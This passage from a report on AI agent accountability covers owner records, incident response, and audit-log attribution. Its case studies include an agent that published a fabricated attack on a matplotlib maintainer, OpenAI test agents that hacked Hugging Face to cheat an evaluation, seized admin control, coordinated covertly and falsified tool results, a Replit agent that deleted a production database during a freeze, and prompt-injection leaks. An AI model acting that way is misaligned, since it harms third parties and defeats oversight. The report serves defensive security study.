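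An owner field can also name someone who has no control over the agent. ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information* reports an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives, two-thirds of whom said they had to take responsibility for AI systems they could not realistically supervise. The complaint is plausible because a senior executive may answer for hundreds of systems that other departments run, though IBM too sells AI governance software.

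The tools for managing agents can create such owners. Microsoft's admin registry identifies agents without an owner, and *Admins can manage agents at scale with bulk lifecycle actions* explains that an administrator can reassign them to managers in bulk. Reassigning them is better than leaving them unowned, and the new owner can edit or delete them. But a manager who receives thirty agents in one afternoon may not know what any of them does, even though the inventory will show them all as owned.

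Blocking an agent may also fail to stop all of its activity. According to Microsoft, blocking an agent built with SharePoint or Microsoft Foundry affects only its availability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, so an agent that also works elsewhere can keep working there after its owner blocks it.

### Excess authority that nobody repairs

Even when everyone knows whose agent it is, it may be no one's job to reduce its access. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes an anonymised case of this. Three developers on one team had turned off the setting that makes a coding agent ask before each command, because the interruptions slowed them down. Their computers also held credentials that could reach the company's live production databases.

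During ordinary debugging, two of the agents each deleted a temporary table from a production system. In both cases, the developer had just created the table and intended to rebuild it. Reviewers matched the agents' settings and session records with the database logs, and concluded that the developers had authorised the work and that no production data was lost. The company did not treat the deletions as security incidents.

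That judgement was reasonable for each deletion, but it left the underlying danger in place. The controls did not distinguish temporary tables from essential ones, so the next task could have destroyed real data. The logs contained the two commands, but nobody had recorded the combination of settings and credentials that made them possible.

Repairing that combination takes several teams. Salomon and colleagues suggest making production access read-only by default, granting more only when a task needs it, and requiring separate approval before an agent changes the structure of a production database. One team manages the agents' settings, another the credentials and a third the database. Each can consider its own part acceptable, and closing the alert does not assign the repair to any of them. The argument is that a process built around single events has no step for giving the repair an owner,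 though the account does not establish that it lacked one in this company.

They propose a lasting record of the exposure that names a person to repair it or accept the risk, sets a review date, and specifies a test that must succeed before anyone can close the record. They predict that such records would lead to more assigned owners and shorter exposures than alerts alone, but they have not tested this. All three work for Bluebear Security, which develops security technology for coding agents. Outsiders cannot check their account because the client's records are confidential.

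## Incident reports: what responders could not establish

The reviewers investigating the two deleted database tables could match each agent's session with the database logs because one company held all the records. When an incident spans organisations, each organisation sees only its own part. Responders have six tasks, each of which depends on some part of the agent's binding.

| Task | What responders need to know | Part of the binding |
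| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify the actor | Which agent took the action, and whether another program could have taken it | Identity |
| Contain it | Where the agent runs, and who may order it to stop | Endpoint and owner |
| Revoke its access | Which credentials it holds, and who else uses them | Identity |
| Establish what it touched | What it could reach, and what it did there | Permissions and identity |
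| Notify those affected | Whose data or accounts it touched, and whom an injured party can contact | Owner |
| Assign responsibility | Who gave the agent its authority, and within what limits | Owner and permissions |

Responders usually work on several tasks at once. A company under attack can shut an intruder out of its own systems without knowing who the intruder is, but it usually needs help from whoever runs the intruder's software to stop that software for good. An operator and the people its agent has harmed may each need to find and notify the other.

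### An agent with a name and no known owner

In February 2026, a volunteer had to search for an agent's owner without any record to start from. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes what happened after he turned down an agent's work. He helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. A GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change that would make the library faster. Willison (2026), writing on 12 February, thought the proposal was clearly AI-generated. Matplotlib accepts new code only if a human can show that they understand it, so Shambaugh closed the request.

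The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, then published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. The agent had searched his past contributions and the wider web for material, and it presented invented details as fact.

From the start, anyone could see which account had proposed the change and that the blog used the same name, but the agent's owner was unknown. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own machines without registering anywhere. Shambaugh wrote that whoever deploys such an agent is responsible for it in theory, but that finding out whose computer it runs on is impossible in practice. GitHub's terms hold the owner of a machine account responsible for its actions, but an outsider can't learn the owner's name from them.

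Shambaugh first made a public appeal for whoever had deployed the agent to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred, and suggested that people who weren't sure whether the agent was theirs check what their agents had been doing. He then asked for forensic tools. A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract the account's activity from GitHub, and Shambaugh used the method to collect fuller data. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours into that period.

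This was good evidence that software was doing the work, but it did not help identify a person. A plot of the agent's activity by time of day did not help either. Much of that activity was a response to other people, so the plot probably showed when American users were awake. Another reader traced the profile picture to Mary Jane Rathbun, a zoologist who died in 1943. The agent's comments were confused. In one, it wrote both that its operator had given it guidance and that it had deployed itself.

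Shambaugh also had to prepare for false claims of ownership, so he asked anyone who came forward to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove that the person controlled the account, but not who they were.

### What the operator's statement left open

The operator came forward six days after the attack but remained anonymous. A statement on the agent's blog described the agent as a kind of social experiment in contributing to scientific software. In it, the operator denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. Most of the operator's messages to the agent were five to ten words long. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it to "act more professional".

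None of this could be checked against independent records. Shambaugh had no logs of the agent's activity outside GitHub, and he pointed out that the operator might have made up the whole statement. He put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted without instructions to attack him, 20% that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human had written it while posing as an AI. These are estimates by the target of the attack. Even a 20% chance that somebody ordered it leaves much of the question of responsibility open, since giving an order and failing to supervise are different faults.

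Even the operator could not fully reconstruct the agent's instructions. OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file that the agent can edit. The published file included instructions not to stand down and to champion free speech, but the operator did not know when those lines had been added or changed. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

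Containment depended entirely on the operator's cooperation. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. That stopped the agent but presumably also destroyed any logs on those machines.

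Naming the owner would probably not have prevented the post. The agent already had an owner who could have stopped it at any time but chose to supervise it very little. Shambaugh makes the best counterargument, that reputation keeps people honest only when others know whom to blame. An operator who expected to be named might have read the posts before they went out. That is plausible, but one case isn't enough to test it.

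During the six days, the attack stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects. With the operator's name, Shambaugh could have asked for a shutdown on the first day. The request might not have worked, because this operator knew about the reaction and left the agent running anyway, but it would have been harder to ignore than an appeal to an unidentified operator.

Shambaugh later found clues to the operator's location and background but did not publish them, to avoid a witch hunt. An intermediary that held the operator's name in confidence, as Chan and colleagues suggest, would have given Shambaugh someone to contact without exposing the operator publicly.

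### How Hugging Face learned whose agents they were

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents came from a test at OpenAI called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can find and exploit security flaws. They were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test.

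In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous agent system was behind the attack. It did not know which model powered the agents, and it named no operator. Its staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 logged events, which let them reconstruct the timeline and list the credentials the attacker had touched. They had closed the route the attacker used to get in, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and reported the incident to the police, but had not finished checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data.

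Hugging Face also had trouble analysing the attack records, a problem unrelated to the attacker's identity. Safeguards on the commercial AI models it first tried blocked the analysis because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company switched to an open model on its own machines.

The technical report that OpenAI later published shows how the two companies worked out that they were investigating the same incident.

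| Date in July 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without naming an operator |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | An alert at OpenAI points to unusual activity in its research systems; staff see no connection with Hugging Face |
| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacts Hugging Face again |
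| 21 | OpenAI publicly acknowledges that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face did not learn that the agents belonged to OpenAI until nine days after the break-in began and a week after it had shut them out. When OpenAI asked about the attack on 17 July, it did not know that its own agents had carried it out.

Three matches connected the investigations on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found. Its records also contained the network name of an OpenAI server and the account at a third company that OpenAI had identified as the agents' storage area. The server's name pointed to OpenAI, but on its own it could have meant that an outsider had hacked OpenAI too. It is unclear when Hugging Face first noticed the name.

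Much of the difficulty came from the credentials the agents used. The agents had found keys on the public web that belonged to Hugging Face's users, including 14 in a single public dataset. When a service checks such a key, it identifies the user's account, just as the accounting service at Harrow Tiles identified Okafor's. Even if OpenAI had kept a perfect record for every agent, with a certificate and a named owner, those requests would have looked the same to Hugging Face. A binding can identify an agent to another organisation only if the agent presents its own credential.

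### The warning of 27 June

OpenAI's agents had also shared a credential inside the company. Many research workloads used it to fetch software packages from a server called Artifactory. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another left messages on this server, and the shared credential could not show which agent had written each message.

On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research systems. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

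The agents' activity made the server fail on 4 July. Investigators then found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and over the next two days it removed the shared credential from new research workloads. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents set up another message board. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication, and that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

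This history suggests that a complete binding would not have prevented the break-in. On 27 June the responders could already identify the test behind the activity, and their company had the power to stop it, but they misjudged the danger. Separate credentials might have shown them how many agents were involved, which could have changed their minds. But removing the shared credential in early July did not stop the agents from communicating again.

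Knowing the operator sooner would probably have shortened the response. It would have added little to Hugging Face's own containment, which did not depend on the attacker's identity. But agents gained administrator control of parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure on 19 July, and OpenAI did not begin shutting down its ExploitGym runs until 20 July. If Hugging Face had been able to warn OpenAI on 13 July, OpenAI might have stopped the tests before the agents gained that control. A warning from a company that has just been hacked is also harder to set aside than an internal alert.

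The holders of other affected accounts might also have heard sooner. OpenAI (2026) reported in a 28 July update to its public statement that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. It was still reviewing the incident and notifying the owners of affected services.

Containment at OpenAI took several rounds. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. No inventory made beforehand could have listed those accounts. OpenAI reported that all workloads from the model family were shut down by 23 July, but then found another version of the model and shut it down on 29 July. A current list of running versions could have helped responders find that version sooner.

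### The records that investigators used

After the incident, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what its agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their six days at the company's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

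They relied on a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and written reasoning of one agent run. From these they estimated that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents had chosen their own names on the board, often based on their test tasks. The investigators at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name, usually used by an important coordinator. Self-chosen names can work well enough among agents but still mislead a human who has no list to check them against.

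To find out who wrote a message, the investigators searched the transcripts for the action that posted it. They did this for 100 randomly chosen messages and concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Some of those agents' transcripts had gaps, so the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of that activity.

This is a high rate of attribution for agents that were never meant to be on a message board. It shows that detailed records of each run can reveal much of what a shared credential hides. But the attribution required OpenAI's private transcripts and about $400,000 worth of free computing credits, neither of which Hugging Face had when it was trying to identify its attacker.

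The records had weaknesses that matter for attribution. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues reconstructed these and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Agents had falsified tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. Every falsification the investigators found was a small and obvious experiment, but they could not rule out subtler ones. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained enough control that they could have edited it. The investigators thought significant alteration unlikely but could not exclude it.

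The investigators also could not read everything themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on the seven questions the investigation would answer. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could redact non-public information. The investigators report that, apart from exceptions they marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

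How much an identity helps an investigator therefore depends on the records attached to it. A certificate would have shown which run an entry belonged to, but it would not have corrected a falsified entry. Even unaltered logs can fit more than one account of who acted.

### Access wider than the task

Responders can know exactly whose credential an agent used and still have trouble because the credential allowed too much. Ganesan summarises a 2025 case in which an agent worked on GitHub through an MCP server. A malicious message in a public repository led the agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents in a public pull request. A single token gave the agent access to every repository the user could reach.

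The owner was clear in this case because the token came from the user. It would have been harder to establish what the agent had accessed. The token covered every private repository the user could open, so a responder would have had to consider all of them and look for evidence of which ones the agent had read. A token for one repository would have limited the search to that repository. Cancelling the token would also have cut off anything else that relied on it.

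Narrower permissions would have prevented this leak. The agent might still have followed the malicious instructions, but it could not have read private repositories that its token did not cover. An inventory entry that read "all repositories" would have been accurate and complete, but it would have prevented the leak only if someone had read it beforehand and narrowed the token. Afterwards, the entry would have shown that the agent had stayed within the access it was given, so the fault lay in how widely someone had set that access.

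Ganesan's account is second-hand and names no victim, so it is better evidence of how such a leak can happen than of how much damage it caused. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) includes a case with a reported loss and no attacker. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a service for building software, reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, after repeated instructions not to make changes.

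The agent was evidently able to do what those instructions forbade. A written record of the freeze would have helped show that the agent had exceeded its authority, and so helped assign responsibility. To save the database, someone would have had to withdraw the agent's permission to change it until the freeze ended.

### Four failure classes from five incidents

Ganesan uses the GitHub leak and four other incidents to argue that credentials for coding agents fail in predictable ways.

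| Incident | What happened | Root cause, according to Ganesan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub MCP leak (2025) | An agent published the contents of private repositories | One token covered every repository the user could reach |
| Comment and Control (2026) | Several coding agents leaked secrets from the repositories they worked on | Secrets lay within the agents' reach, and the agents treated untrusted text as instructions |
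| Coding-agent exploits (2025–2026) | Attackers obtained tokens and got around limits on what agents could do | The controls ran inside the agent, where repository content could turn them off |
| Nx "s1ngularity" (2025) | Malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines | Any program on the machine could read the keys |
| Shai-Hulud worm (2025–2026) | A self-spreading program stole publishing tokens and put copies of itself into the victims' packages | Long-lived tokens worked from any machine |

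The first of Ganesan's four failure classes is "ambient bearer secrets", meaning credentials that any program near the agent can read and anyone can then use. The second is "in-agent controls", meaning safeguards that run inside the process they are supposed to restrain. The third is "over-broad scope", meaning credentials that allow more than the task requires or last longer than it does. The fourth is "missing attribution", which leaves a service unable to tell an agent from its human user.

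The first three classes correspond closely to the root causes in the table, which does not list missing attribution as the root cause of any incident. Missing attribution may well have made the incidents harder to investigate, but these five cases give no reason to think that better attribution would have stopped them. Similarly, at matplotlib and Hugging Face, the missing name delayed the response but did not cause the attack.

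Better credentials could have prevented some of the harm. The Shai-Hulud worm spread because a stolen publishing token worked for whoever held it. A credential that works only on its owner's machine would have been much less useful to the worm, although malicious software on that machine might still have used it. A complete binding does not fix weak safeguards inside the agent.

Ganesan chose publicly analysed incidents that illustrated different mechanisms. The variety in the table therefore results from the selection, and five cases cannot show how common each class is. A missing endpoint was not central to any of them. That may mean that missing endpoints seldom cause trouble, or only that people who publish analyses of stolen credentials have little reason to mention a missing endpoint.

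### What the Agent Incident Registry can count

A larger collection might show how often incomplete bindings hinder responders. The Agent Incident Registry contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, press reports and court records, found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Each record has a permanent number, a link to a source and a supporting quotation, and the registry marks facts that the source does not establish as unknown.

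The registry separates events that hurt someone from demonstrations that something could go wrong.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| A failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A vulnerability that someone reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 285 are vulnerability reports or demonstrations, and only five of those involved actual harm. In a typical demonstration, the researcher already knows which agent acted and who ran it, so nobody has to search for an owner. The other 202 records are more relevant to incident response.

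Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action itself, 81 (24%) involved actual harm. That share depends heavily on which sources are included. It rises to 31% without the largest source, a security researcher's website, and to 40% without the ten largest. Kumar and colleagues stress that none of these figures is an estimate of the risk of using an agent, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident.

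The registry contains little information about bindings. Its main fields include the type of system, its maker, its degree of autonomy and how the event began, but not the agent's owner or operator. It has a field for the agent's access to tools, but the value is unknown in all 487 records. For 390 records, the sources do not establish whether any safeguard worked. Information about the agent's authority was also too sparse to analyse.

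An unknown value means that the public source left the fact out, though the responders may have known it. Companies have good reasons not to publish their agents' permissions, and some facts emerge only later, as the operator's name did after Hugging Face's first disclosure. The registry therefore can't establish how often bindings are incomplete, but it does show how rarely outsiders can learn what an agent was allowed to do.

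The records are fairly reliable as summaries of what people reported. A second reviewer checked all of them but could see the first reviewer's labels, so the check does not measure how often two people would independently agree. Thirty records rest on second-hand reports. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

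The selection of published incidents is harder to correct. Kumar and colleagues note that people seldom report controls that held, and that companies with established disclosure programmes are more visible than others. Bindings probably affect the selection too. If a log shows only an employee's account, investigators may blame the employee and never learn that an agent acted. A registry of agent incidents would then omit the case, even though the lack of an agent identity did the most damage in it. A team with a complete record, by contrast, may trace a bad payment and stop the agent within an hour, and then have no reason to publish anything.

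The responders in the best-documented cases were also unusually capable. Hugging Face had security staff and AI models that it could run on its own machines. Shambaugh already understood how OpenClaw agents worked and could spend hours that same day on a public reply. He expects the next thousand targets "won't be ready".

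## Why ordinary logs cannot replace a missing binding

The investigators at OpenAI could match messages to agents because they had private transcripts of each run. Most companies have only ordinary audit logs. Even if every entry is accurate and names both the agent and its user, the log may not show which of the user's instructions the agent was carrying out.

In June 2026, two researchers published a proof that no analysis of such logs can recover the missing information, and a design for a gateway that records it while the agent works. The proof is short, and its practical importance depends on what real logs contain.

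### The proof

The argument uses four ideas:

- An event is one recorded action, such as reading a file. It has attributes: the user, the agent, the resource, the outcome and the time. *E* is the set of all events, and *a* is the function that gives each event its attributes.
- A causal link joins two events when the log shows that one led to the other. *C* is the set of these links.
- A delegation is one grant of authority, such as a request from Okafor to an agent to summarise spending on suppliers. *D* is the set of delegations.
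- The relation *R* assigns events to delegations. It contains the pair (*d*, *e*) when event *e* took place under delegation *d*.

An ordinary log contains *E*, *C* and *a*, but not *R*. We can write this as a function *F* that takes everything that happened and returns what the log keeps:

*F*(*E*, *C*, *a*, *D*, *R*) = (*E*, *C*, *a*)

The proposition is that *R* is not identifiable, meaning that nobody can work it out from the log. In symbols, *F*(*E*, *C*, *a*, *D*, *R*) = *F*(*E*, *C*, *a*, *D*, *R′*) for two different relations *R* and *R′*.

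To prove this, take at least two events and two delegations, *d*₁ and *d*₂. Choose two different groups of events, *S* and *S′*, each with at least one event but not all of them. Let *R* assign the events in *S* to *d*₁ and the rest to *d*₂, and let *R′* do the same with *S′*. The two relations differ because *S* and *S′* differ. But *F* discards the relation, so both produce the same log, and no method that uses only the log can determine which relation was true.

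With two events, *R* and *R′* can differ only in which delegation gets which event, but with three or more, they can also group the events differently. Six events can be assigned to two delegations in 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways if each event belongs to exactly one delegation and neither delegation is empty.

The proof assumes that no attribute in the log depends on the delegation. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this assumption, so the assumption is what needs testing.

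### Six events and two answers

Suppose Okafor uses an agent called desk-03 for office work at Harrow Tiles. One morning she asks it to summarise the supplier contracts and, at about the same time, to prepare notes for a pay review. The agent works in Google Drive, the messaging service Slack and Confluence, where the company keeps its internal pages. Every log entry correctly names Okafor and desk-03. The last two columns show two ways to assign the events to the two tasks.

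| Event | Time | Logged action | Trace | Assignment A | Assignment B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *e*₁ | 10:00:02 | Drive: read "Supplier contracts" | T1 | Suppliers | Suppliers |
| *e*₂ | 10:00:05 | Slack: search the finance channel | T2 | Suppliers | Pay review |
| *e*₃ | 10:00:09 | Drive: read "Staff salaries" | T3 | Pay review | Suppliers |
| *e*₄ | 10:00:14 | Confluence: write "Supplier summary" | T4 | Suppliers | Suppliers |
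| *e*₅ | 10:00:18 | Confluence: write "Pay review notes" | T5 | Pay review | Pay review |
| *e*₆ | 10:00:21 | Slack: post in a channel shared with suppliers | T6 | Suppliers | Suppliers |

An investigator asks what the supplier task touched. Under assignment A, it touched the contracts, the finance channel, the summary page and the shared channel. Under assignment B, it touched the salary file instead of the finance channel. In that case, one task read everybody's salary and then posted a message that outside companies could see, so Harrow Tiles may have to check for a leak and warn its staff.

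The salary file's obvious connection with the pay review is a reason to prefer Assignment A only if the agent kept to its tasks, and the investigator is trying to find out whether it did. Reading the Slack post might show whether it contained any salaries, but not under which task the agent had opened the file.

Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for the general problem, in which a service accepts a valid credential but nobody can connect the action with a task that a human authorised. They consider such a call more dangerous than one with no credential, because it looks legitimate. In this example, even a complete record of desk-03's identity, permissions, owner and endpoint would not connect the action with a task that a human authorised.

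### Sessions, time windows and traces

A session identifier links events that follow from one login. Okafor's single session covers both tasks, so all six events share one identifier and appear as one group. When an agent starts sub-agents, each may have its own session, so one task can appear as several.

Time windows group events that happen close together. All six events fall within 19 seconds, so a 30-second window combines the two tasks. Shortening the window doesn't help, because the tasks are interleaved. Under either assignment, any window that includes the whole supplier task also includes part of the pay review.

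A trace is more precise. Programs pass a trace identifier along with a request so that engineers can see which operations the request caused. In the table, each action has its own trace, which can happen when an agent calls several tools separately, so grouping by trace would produce six tasks.

More complete tracing would help but would not remove the problem, because a trace groups actions by what triggered them, not by who authorized them. An agent might retry a failed action the next day, under the same delegation but in a new trace. A nightly timer might start work on ten people's requests, which would put ten delegations in one trace.

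### What a log needs

The two researchers give four requirements for a log from which an investigator can recover delegations:

1. Every event carries a delegation identifier, which always stands for the same grant of authority. If software reuses the identifier for another task, the two tasks merge in the log.
2. The delegation identifier is separate from the trace identifier, so that one delegation can cover several traces and one trace can contain several delegations.
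3. When an agent delegates part of its work, the new delegation has its own identifier and a link to its parent. An investigator can then include everything that sub-agents did.
4. Different tools use the same words for the same kinds of action and resource. For example, "get", "download" and "readFile" all become "read".

They add that when logs will serve as evidence, something other than the agent must create the identifier and tie it to a verified user or service. Otherwise, a compromised agent could label its actions with somebody else's delegation.

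The first three requirements establish which events belong to a delegation, including those of its sub-agents. The fourth makes this easier to determine when several tools are involved, but is not needed to prove it.

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) would also require the system to find every result that agents later derived from improperly accessed data. If desk-03 copied a salary from the file to a page and another agent used the page in a report, a list of reads and writes might not show that the salary had reached the report.

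### The gateway

The researchers call their record format CIM, short for common information model. A gateway between the agents and their tools writes the records. It may be a separate program that all network traffic passes through, a wrapper inside the agent's software, or a component of the tools themselves. For each call, the gateway does the following:

1. It intercepts the call and notes the tool, the operation and the outcome.
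2. It attaches a delegation identifier, which it has created or checked, and any link to a parent delegation.
3. It translates the operation into the common vocabulary, using fixed rules.
4. It writes a log entry with at least the time, an event number, the delegation, the user, the agent, the tool and the action.

The gateway does not read prompts or file contents, and it does not block anything. If a call arrives without a delegation, the gateway logs the delegation as unknown instead of inferring one. Besanson (2026) similarly argues in *SARC* that in regulated settings the running system should generate the audit trail, so that nobody has to reconstruct it later.

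If desk-03 used such a gateway, the six entries would carry two delegation identifiers, and the investigator could filter on the one for the supplier task. But an agent that calls a tool directly leaves no entry in the gateway's log. If a company allows calls that bypass the gateway, a missing entry doesn't prove that no call was made.

### What the evaluation measured

The main test was a simulation with 10,000 users, 100,000 agents and 3,000 runs of each of three kinds of task. It compared the gateway with three ways of grouping ordinary log entries: by trace, by time window, and by a combination of traces, sessions, time, user, agent and tool. Only 60–80% of events had a trace identifier.

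Recall is the share of a delegation's events that a method gathered into the right group. The table gives the median recall and, in brackets, the fifth percentile, which shows how badly each method did on the hardest cases. A trace group is a set of events connected by causal links.

| Kind of task | Traces only | Time window | Combined method | Trace groups per delegation (median) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
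| Parallel work in several tools | 6% (3%) | 100% (79%) | 100% (100%) | 35 |
| Work shared with sub-agents | 100% (50%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 1 |
| Repeated attempts after failures | 4% (3%) | 100% (68%) | 100% (100%) | 55 |

Traces did very badly on two of the three kinds of task, which fits the argument that traces and delegations are different things. The other methods had excellent recall, but recall does not penalize a method for including events from another delegation. A 30-second window would score 100% for both of Okafor's tasks while mixing them together. The evaluation did not measure how many wrong events each method included.

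A second measure, ambiguity, counts how many groupings remain possible. For time windows, the median was 169 for parallel work, 10,856 for work with sub-agents and 130 for repeated attempts. The combined method's median was between 1,107 and 107,718. Traces alone had a median of one in all three cases but found only 6% or 4% of the events in two of them, so a method can leave only one possible grouping and still be badly wrong.

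The researchers report two figures inconsistently. Their discussion attributes the 79% to the combined method and the 10,856 to traces, but their tables attribute both to time windows. The sub-agent test was also easier than intended, because every delegation happened to produce one connected trace.

The gateway's 100% recall and ambiguity of one were guaranteed, because it wrote the delegation identifiers that the researchers used as the correct answers, and the scores cover only calls that passed through it. The researchers set that coverage at 80% in the simulation. If a fifth of real calls bypassed the gateway, an investigator would get exact answers only about the other four-fifths.

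The measured overhead is more informative because it did not follow from the design. In a smaller test with real tool calls and about 70,000 events, a log entry grew from 341 to 588 bytes. The gateway added 0.01 milliseconds to a typical call and no more than 0.29 milliseconds to 95% of calls. At the simulation's assumed volumes of 200,000 to 2 million delegations a day, with 20 to 500 events each, the extra fields would take up about 1 to 250 gigabytes a day.

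The gateway also shortened the queries investigators have to write. A search for sensitive data that an agent read and then sent outside the company took 8–14 steps with ordinary logs and two or three with CIM. The researchers counted the steps themselves and did not time investigators at work. Searches took about as long to run either way.

### Logs that already reveal the delegation

The proof fails if the log contains any attribute that differs from one delegation to the next. The simplest way to add such an attribute is to give the agent a new credential for each delegation, as long as the services log which credential they received and the company records which task each credential was for.

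Some services already log enough to separate most of an agent's events by task. Microsoft says every access token from its Entra identity service contains a unique identifier, which appears in the logs of Exchange, SharePoint, Teams and Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach Microsoft's services. If desk-03 used one token for the supplier task and another for the pay review, an investigator could tell most of the two tasks' events apart, though some summary entries and background processes in Exchange lack the identifier. Microsoft acknowledges that before these identifiers existed, investigators had to combine several tables, "often with limited accuracy".

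Drive's log is less helpful. Google's *Drive log events* lists fields including the user, the application's name and OAuth identifier, and whether the application was acting for the user under a company-wide grant. It lists no field for a token or a task, although Google warns that the list is not exhaustive. The listed fields would not distinguish between two tasks that one user gives to the same agent. Harrow Tiles could register desk-03 as a new application for every task, but few companies would want to manage that many registrations.

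When Slack's own assistant, Slackbot, acts for a user, the audit log can show the delegation. According to Slack's *Audit Logs API methods & actions*, an entry can list Slackbot as the acting agent and include a channel, message and thread. These details are probably enough to tell requests apart if each has its own message. However, Slack generally records a user as the actor, and its sample entry has a session identifier but no field for a delegation.

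Other systems preserve the user's identity without identifying the task. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, can log a "source identity" that stays the same when a program switches roles. A proposal for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, would pass along the identifier of the user who delegated authority. Either would help an investigator who doesn't know whose agent acted, but Okafor gave desk-03 both tasks, so her name can't distinguish between them.

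The result therefore applies to many logs, but not all. Investigators working across several services may get a clear answer from one service's logs and an ambiguous answer from another's.

### The price of one credential per task

Creating and checking an extra credential takes very little computing time. *AIP* (2026), which proposes signed delegation tokens for MCP and A2A, measured less than a quarter of a millisecond per tool call. Over ten runs of a complete exchange between two agents, the tokens accounted for less than 0.13% of the total time. Ten runs is a small sample, but the model's response time is so much longer that the conclusion probably holds.

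Limiting each credential to what its task needs costs more. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to determine which actions a task requires. Each server involved has to do this separately, at a cost of $0.002 to $0.038 per task. For 1,000 tasks a day that each use three servers, the total would be $6 to $114 a day. Attribution alone does not require this step, since a broad credential can still be unique to one task.

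Deciding where one delegation ends and the next begins is harder. Surapani and colleagues point out that a request such as "triage these tickets" expresses a goal without listing the permitted actions. If Okafor adds "and tell the suppliers" ten minutes later, the software has to treat this as either part of the first delegation or a new one. The proof takes the set of delegations as given, so it does not help with that choice.

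An agent may also keep working after the user who authorised it has logged out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that are limited in scope and time and that the agent cannot transfer. It leaves organisations to decide whether a credential should expire, pass to someone else or require fresh approval if the agent is still running when the user's session ends.

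The software also has to keep the tasks apart. If desk-03 holds both tokens in the same running program, it could use the pay-review token to open the salary file for the supplier task, and the log would clearly but wrongly attribute the access to the pay review.

### When agents delegate to other agents

A separate credential identifies the first delegation but not necessarily later ones. OAuth token exchange lets an agent swap a user's token for a new one that names the agent as the current actor. If that agent passes the work on, the next token can also list the earlier actors. But services must ignore those earlier names when deciding whether to allow an action, and the standard does not require each agent to sign its own step.

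It also doesn't require the server to check that the two tokens in an exchange come from the same delegation. A compromised agent could present Okafor's token from the supplier task together with another agent's token from the pay review. The server might find both tokens valid and sign a record of a delegation that never happened.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways to preserve and check the path from one agent to the next. The six differ partly in how much of the path they disclose, since a company may not want every supplier to see which agents it uses. Another draft on the Internet Engineering Task Force's website would have each visible agent sign its own participation and link the signatures so that later changes can be detected. Both are proposals, and both depend on participation along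 the whole path. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a formal result that one unverifiable agent undermines verification for every agent after it.

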